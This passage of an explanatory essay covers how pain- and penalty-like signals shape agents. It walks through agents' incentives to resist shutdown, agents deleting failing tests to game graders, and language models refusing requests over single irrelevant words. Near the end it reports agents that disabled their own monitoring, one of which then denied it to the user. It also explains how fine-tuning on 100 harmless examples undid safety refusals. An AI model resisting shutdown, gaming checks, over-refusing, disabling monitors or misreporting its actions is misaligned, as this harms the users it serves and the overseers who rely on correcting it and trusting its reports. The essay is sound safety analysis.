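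In a small grid where a robot and a cat could injure each other, less selfish robots did less harm. An ordinary robot with a penalty of 100 for hurting the cat also did less harm, so imagining oneself in another's place is useful mainly for harms that the designer hasn't listed. The program also gave the less selfish robots information that a real robot wouldn't have about the cat's position when the cat was out of view.

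*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases a harder test on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who breaks a water vat to save a child inside. The task gave the agent 1 point for reaching a goal and took away 0.01 per step, with no points for rescuing anyone and no penalty for breaking vats. But an agent that climbed into a vat stayed stuck until the end of the run, so it could learn from its own experience how being trapped affected it.

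The method estimates how good each situation would be under many randomly chosen rewards. It uses these estimates to add a bonus for improving the other person's situation and a penalty for side effects such as broken vats. In the four layouts with a trapped person, the agent rescued them at least 99.5% of the time. Bussmann and colleagues' agent did well only where the person was close to its route. When Tong and colleagues removed the bonus and kept the penalty, their agent almost never rescued anyone, so a rule against causing damage can also stop an agent from helping.

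Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested groups of agents. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used that prediction to estimate other agents' rewards from what it saw them do. In one game, five agents had to get out of a room, and the door opened only if three of them pulled a lever at the same time. Each of the three lost 1 point, and each agent at the door gained 10. Selfish agents never pulled the lever. With two of the methods tested, agents that estimated one another's rewards reached the best possible total of 17 points. Agents that made these estimates also learned to clean a shared river so that apples would grow, about as well as agents that knew the others' true rewards.

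The same study shows that attention to others' rewards can make an agent more dangerous. In a third game, an agent could fire a beam that took 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. Some agents were inequality-averse, meaning they were penalized for earning more or less than others. An agent that was behind could therefore benefit from firing at one that was ahead. When these agents knew the others' true rewards, they either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total was −1,935. To protect people, the signal has to penalize the agent when they are injured, however well they are doing relative to the agent.

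### When the other is different

All these estimates are less reliable than pain, because an agent can sense damage to its own body but has to infer damage to someone else's. The inference worked in the experiments partly because the agents produced expressions in the same way. Yoshida and Man's agent could therefore learn to read its partner's energy from the partner's expressions by practicing on its own expressions. In one version, the partner couldn't move, and the agent had to carry food to it along a corridor. The pair survived for about 2,800 steps when the agent had learned to read expressions and 1,200 when it hadn't.

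A robot and a person are much less alike. Suppose a care robot can tolerate water at 80°C. If it imagines itself in a 60°C bath, it will find nothing wrong, but the water would scald a person. Similarly, Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot might enjoy being plugged into a wall socket, while a cat wouldn't. They suggest letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly for it.

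An agent that responds to visible distress can also miss harm that people don't show, such as a slow poisoning or a stolen password. If its penalty depends on the distress it sees, it can reduce the penalty by turning its camera away. It is therefore better to measure harm to people directly where possible, for example with a force sensor in the bumper and limits based on how much force human tissue can tolerate, and to keep those measurements out of the agent's control. Imagined experience can provide extra warnings about harms that nobody has measured.

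### Damage to the robot, to others, or to both

Suppose someone steps in front of a delivery robot that is moving too fast to stop completely. It has three options:

| Option | Delivery reward | Chance of damage to robot | Chance of injury to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Brake | 8 | 5% | 2% |
| Swerve into a wall | 0 | 60% | 0% |

The designer sets the penalty at 100 for damage to the robot and 1,000 for injury to a person. The expected scores then depend on which penalties are in force:

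| Penalty for | Keep going | Brake | Swerve | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 8 | 0 | Keep going |
| Damage to itself | 9 | 3 | −60 | Keep going |
| Injury to others | −90 | −12 | 0 | Swerve |
| Both | −91 | −17 | −60 | Brake |

A penalty for damage to the robot does not protect the person when it is the only penalty. Combining it with the injury penalty makes the person less safe, because the robot then accepts a 2% chance of injuring them to avoid the wall. To make the robot swerve again, the designer must raise the injury penalty above 3,150 or lower the damage penalty below about 22. A hard limit is more reliable. If the robot may choose only actions with less than a 1% chance of injury, it has to swerve, and it can still use the damage penalty to choose between two safe routes.

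The robot in the cat experiment shows how self-protection can turn into aggression. Its only goal was to stay operative, which earned it 1 point per step. The more selfish versions hurt the cat more often and survived longer, because the cat was the only thing that could hurt them and it left the grid once injured.

### Why an agent might resist being switched off

A person who reaches for an agent's off switch can threaten its rewards. Suppose a robot expects to earn 100 more points if it stays on and none if its operator turns it off. Driving away from the operator takes time worth 5 points, so the robot gains 95 points by doing so, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival.

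Such a reason to resist exists only if all of these conditions hold:

- The objective includes rewards that the agent would earn after the moment of shutdown.
- The agent expects more from staying on than from being off.
- It can do something that makes shutdown less likely.
- It has learned these facts from experience or can work them out.

A robot that doesn't plan ahead won't have learned to avoid an off switch if there was none in its training. And if a robot's objective covers only a single delivery, staying on after the parcel arrives does nothing to further that objective.

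A pain-like penalty doesn't necessarily make resisting shutdown more attractive. If the robot expects to lose 20 of its 100 points to damage, staying on is worth only 80. If it expected to lose 120, it would do better switched off. Negative rewards cause the same reversal in theories of agents that can die. But the incentive to resist grows if the designer counts shutdown itself as damage. With a 100-point penalty for losing power, the robot that expects to lose 20 points to damage gains 180 by staying on, before subtracting the 5 for driving away. The robot may also learn to keep away from operators if its sensors register damage whenever one picks it up.

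Concern for others can also give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a robot loses 1,000 points for any injury that happens near it, and it expects that staying on will lower the chance of one by 10 percentage points. Staying on then saves it 100 points on average. The designer can avoid this incentive by penalizing only injuries the robot causes, but the robot will then have less reason to rescue anyone.

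### Designs that leave the switch alone

One remedy changes how the training algorithm treats a shutdown. If the algorithm counts the robot's future reward after a shutdown as zero, the robot learns that shutdown is a loss. Under an approach researchers call indifference, the algorithm instead fills in the reward the robot would have expected if it had stayed on. With a reward of 1 for the current step, a discount factor of 0.99 and an expected future reward of 100, the learning target is 100 instead of 1. The robot then gains nothing by driving away and still loses the 5 points. The estimate has to be accurate, because a robot credited with 120 points would try to get someone to switch it off. An indifferent robot also has no reason to keep its off switch working.

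Some learning methods already have a similar property for temporary interruptions. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analyzed agents whose operators sometimes take over their actions. They showed that Q-learning can still learn the best behavior for a world without interruptions, because it values a state by the best action available there, regardless of what the operator made the agent do. A method that learns from the actions the agent takes, including forced ones, may learn to avoid places where operators often step in, unless the designer modifies it.

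Another approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want. In the off-switch game, analysed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot treats a person's decision to switch it off as information about what that person wants. Suppose the robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and can stop the plan, letting them decide is worth 6 on average, because they would stop it only in the bad case.

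This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the person makes more mistakes. If the plan has a 95% chance of being good, going ahead is worth 8.5. A person who always stops bad plans but also stops a fifth of the good ones lowers the value of waiting to 7.6, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. So a designer who relies on the robot's uncertainty still needs a switch that cuts the power directly and the robot can't reach.

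## Do these lessons hold for agents built on language models?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. It becomes an agent when software carries out what it writes, for example by running its code or sending its messages, and returns the results to it as text. Such an agent can delete a company's data or attack another computer, so its developers need signals that keep it from doing harm.

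### Where the signals enter

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names two common methods and describes how fragile the results are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model earns reward for answers that people are likely to prefer. Direct preference optimization skips the reward and makes the preferred answer in each pair of answers more probable.

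Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, where a grader can lower the reward for misconduct. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if its code passes every test. It passes honestly 40% of the time, but always passes if it deletes the failing tests, which gains it 0.6 points on average. If the grader catches one deletion in ten and subtracts 5 points, the expected penalty is only 0.5 points, so training still favors cheating. A penalty of 7 points would reverse this. But penalizing only the deletions the grader catches can also teach the agent to hide them, which could make cheating the higher-scoring choice again.

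A rule or a monitor can also stop a task while the agent is working. OpenAI credits part of its GPT-6 Astra model's improved conduct to grading during reinforcement learning, and it monitors agents in use for misalignment, or behavior that conflicts with what people intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

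Two features of pain have no counterpart in agents built on language models. A language model has no body, so it has no nociceptors to detect approaching damage, and the harm it does is to files, accounts and people. Most models also stop learning once they are in use. If a monitor blocks an agent from deleting a database, the agent can read the error message and change its plan. But unless someone stores that message, it is gone when the next session begins, and the block, like the prosthetic hand's reflex, doesn't change later behavior.

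### Safety training that a hundred examples can undo

Many users of a model train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how fine-tuning affects refusals. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. They gave one copy extra safety training on 256 examples and another on about 10,000, then fine-tuned each on 100 harmless examples of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

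| Safety training | Before | After 100 examples | After 100, with LoRA | After 5,000, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6% | 75% | 2% | 45% |
| 256 extra examples | 0% | 86% | 25% | 59% |
| 10,000 extra examples | 0% | 60% | 11% | 31% |

At the batch size used, training on 100 examples updates the weights only 25 times. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another developer, did about as badly. With about forty times as much safety training, Llama's rate of harmful compliance after fine-tuning fell only from 86% to 60%.

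The choice of harmless examples makes a difference, but choosing them carefully may not be enough. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites evidence that harmless examples do more damage if they resemble harmful ones inside the model. When Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples that should have conflicted least with safety, the models still complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

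The fine-tuning was harsh enough that it also cut the released model's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 55%. Other researchers blame aggressive training settings for much of the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues tested only two mid-sized models and didn't study safety training that uses reinforcement learning, so the figures may not hold for the largest systems.

Restoring refusals was as easy as removing them. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce harmful compliance to 0% after the fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after the fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with an apology, with no further training, reduced harmful compliance from 60% to 2% in the copy with the most safety training and from 86% to 35% in the copy with 256 examples.

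The researchers also looked at which words each layer of the network favored. After fine-tuning, the score for words of refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for words of compliance rose earlier and went higher. For example, the model refuses if refusal scores 12 and compliance 9. If fine-tuning lowers refusal to 11 and raises compliance to 14, the model complies, even though most of what led to the refusal is still there.

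This looks partly like extinction, because the old response survives and ten safety examples bring it back, roughly as two stray shocks did in Gershman's rats. But the fine-tuning included no harmful requests, so it gave the models no evidence that refusing had become unnecessary. In that respect they are closer to the robot that forgets the stairs while it learns about the kitchen. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found a similar loss after training on math problems, film reviews and code. It treats the loss as forgetting and adapts remedies from continual learning.

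A rat's extinguished fear can return over time without further training, but a stored model's weights don't change, so weakened refusals stay weak until someone retrains or prompts the model. Developers therefore have to retest refusals after every round of training, including rounds unrelated to safety. Mixing a few safety examples into each round takes little extra compute and would work much like a fear model's danger buffer.

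### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful outside the task it was trained on, which is worse than weakening its refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

Training on other narrow datasets has the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers to general questions from 0% to 40.7%.

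Fear in mice spreads more readily to stimuli that resemble the original one, but here misalignment spread from flawed code to hostile conversation, which have little in common on the surface. The spread seems to depend on the purpose that the training examples suggest. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that when Betley and colleagues trained models on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

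The same paper offers an explanation. A model learns from its original text to imitate many sorts of people, and fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen a character it had already learned. The researchers found a small set of internal patterns that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Removing those patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had received no bad data made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse, as one would expect if each subject were further evidence of the same bad character.

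How far the change spreads is hard to measure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it was broad but uneven. They used the model's internal state before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the reported rate of misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure can misclassify a model that has become incompetent as malicious. It also treats emergent misalignment as distinct from the weakened refusals that Guo and colleagues studied. A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still give friendly answers to ordinary questions.

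Language models can also generalize caution too far. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models and found that adding one irrelevant word to a request could change whether a model refused it. The paper calls this change the model's "fear" of the word, a label for a refusal rate that implies no emotion. A model that refuses because of one such word resembles the robot that stops at a dark rug, since both respond to a surface feature instead of the danger itself.

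A designer who expects a penalty for one bad act to affect only that act or similar ones could therefore be badly wrong about a language model. The effect of the security course suggests making the reason for each lesson plain in the training data. Developers also need to test how the model behaves in situations far from anything the training covered.

### Points against imaginary pain

Researchers have borrowed a method from animal studies to test whether language models weigh reward against pain. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with a short text game. Each model picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points, with the stated goal of earning as many as it could. The researchers then added a warning that picking 3 would bring momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely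 mild" to "excruciating". They ran each version 50 times. Without the warning, every model picked 3 every time.

On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 when the pain was slight and mostly gave up the point once the pain passed a threshold. Each extra unit of pain multiplied GPT-4o's odds of picking 3 by about 0.2. At that rate, a model that picks 3 in 80% of runs would do so in 44% after one more unit and 14% after two. Across these tests and similar ones that promised pleasure, four of the nine models made a clear trade-off at least once.

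Two other models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2, avoided the pain however mild it was, as if they followed a fixed rule. Keeling and colleagues suggest this may come from safety training. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three quarters of runs with "extremely intense" pain but rarely refused when the pain was "excruciating", so it apparently didn't rank the words as a person would.

These models are old now, and later studies make the trade-offs look less like stable preferences. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with things that could happen to a model, such as shutdown, deletion and closer human oversight, and added free time as a reward. They tested eight models on six such outcomes. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome showed a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

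Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined the internal state of one model, Gemma-2-9B, as it played the original game. They could distinguish pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the earliest layers, though much of that signal came from the prompts' wording. Pushing the model's internal state toward pleasure or pain shifted its preference between options 2 and 3, so the model used this information when it chose.

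None of this tests reward override in a trained agent. The points and the pain were both words in a prompt, and neither changed the model's weights. The agent that deletes failing tests is more like the rat that accepts a shock for two pellets, because reward and penalty both shape what the agent learns.

### Turning up "fear" and "pain" inside a model

Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over sentences about pain and subtract the average for other sentences to get a direction that represents pain in that model. They can then steer the model by adding this direction to the lists as it runs, to test whether the direction affects behavior.

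Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found such a direction in 25 models. In their freer set of sentences, it ranked a random pain sentence above a random control sentence at least 93% of the time. They then steered a version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters and had it choose between two buttons. The table shows how often it chose the first option:

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
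|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The pain direction made this model destroy things, including itself, whereas pain makes an animal protect itself. The model wasn't seeking relief either, because steering reduced how often it pressed a penalty-free button labeled as relieving its pain, from 86% of trials to 56%. It also didn't clearly prefer harm. On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both when asked which would be better to press and when asked which would be worse. It still answered factual questions as accurately as it did without steering.

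The effect depends on the strength of the steering. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on the order of the buttons. Conversations in which a user insulted or manipulated the model also activated the direction, but without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials. So far, nobody has shown that this danger arises in ordinary use, without researchers intervening on the model.

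The direction's connection to pain is also uncertain. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced part of the evidence with simple word statistics, which can't represent a state of the model. But those statistics barely separated pain from intense pleasure, while the directions from language models separated the two in every case.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more useful effect from adding a fear direction to a model that judges from photographs whether a building is safe after an earthquake. The model originally flagged only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings, with no false alarms. Adding the fear direction raised the number of unsafe buildings it flagged to 28. A random direction and a happiness direction had no significant effect.

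But the model hadn't become better at recognizing damage. Zhou's measure of how well it told unsafe buildings from the rest fell from 1.52 to 1.03. A separate measure, of how much evidence it needed before raising an alarm, fell sharply. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 10 of the 28 buildings that weren't in the unsafe class. By the smoke detector principle, 18 more correct alarms are well worth 10 false ones if a missed building could collapse on people. An engineer could get a similar trade-off by lowering the alarm threshold directly, without any "fear".

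Researchers name these directions after the sentences or pictures they used to find them, and the names are a poor guide to what the directions do. A designer who strengthened the "pain" direction to make an agent more careful would have made it less careful.

### What a model says, and what it might feel

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models report the pain direction when it is active. He added it to three models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed, offering pain as one of the answers. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. When the direction stayed active during the question, at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

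A simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers could still tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, and two of the models learned to report the state perfectly after some training. The state also affected what the models did. Under the pain direction, the Qwen model deleted the user's photos in 80 to 83% of trials when it could have turned on a lamp instead. An overseer who relied on asking the model would have missed both the state and its effect on behavior.

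Language models learn from text in which people describe pain, so they can write convincingly about suffering whatever their internal state. Developers also train many models to deny having feelings, and a denial from one of these models is no better evidence of its internal state than a complaint. Tagliabue and colleagues had to train this denial out of their models before the models would engage with the buttons.

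These experiments don't show whether a model feels anything. Keeling and colleagues point out that when an animal weighs food against pain, we infer that it feels something partly because it evolved with a body and a nervous system like ours, which a language model lacks. Tagliabue and colleagues leave open whether the state they found is conscious, and they count the lack of relief-seeking as one difference from pain.

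### Agents that switched off their monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the systems meant to catch their misconduct. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent making a repair on October 3 turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier received an instruction not to send messages while searching the history of a workplace chat program, and it treated this instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Sol.

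In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program to a new setup. It removed the program's monitor so the code would match an example it was copying, then told the user it hadn't. The Korea Times also reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off.

A larger penalty for misconduct wouldn't have helped once the monitor was gone, because the agents had disabled these signals rather than outweighed or gamed them. The agents resemble Brand's patient Charles only in part, since no shock was getting in their way. They had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet, but that this could be "benign" over-persistence with a task.

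Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach would guard against either motive. The false denial is a reason to check the monitor's state directly instead of asking the agent.
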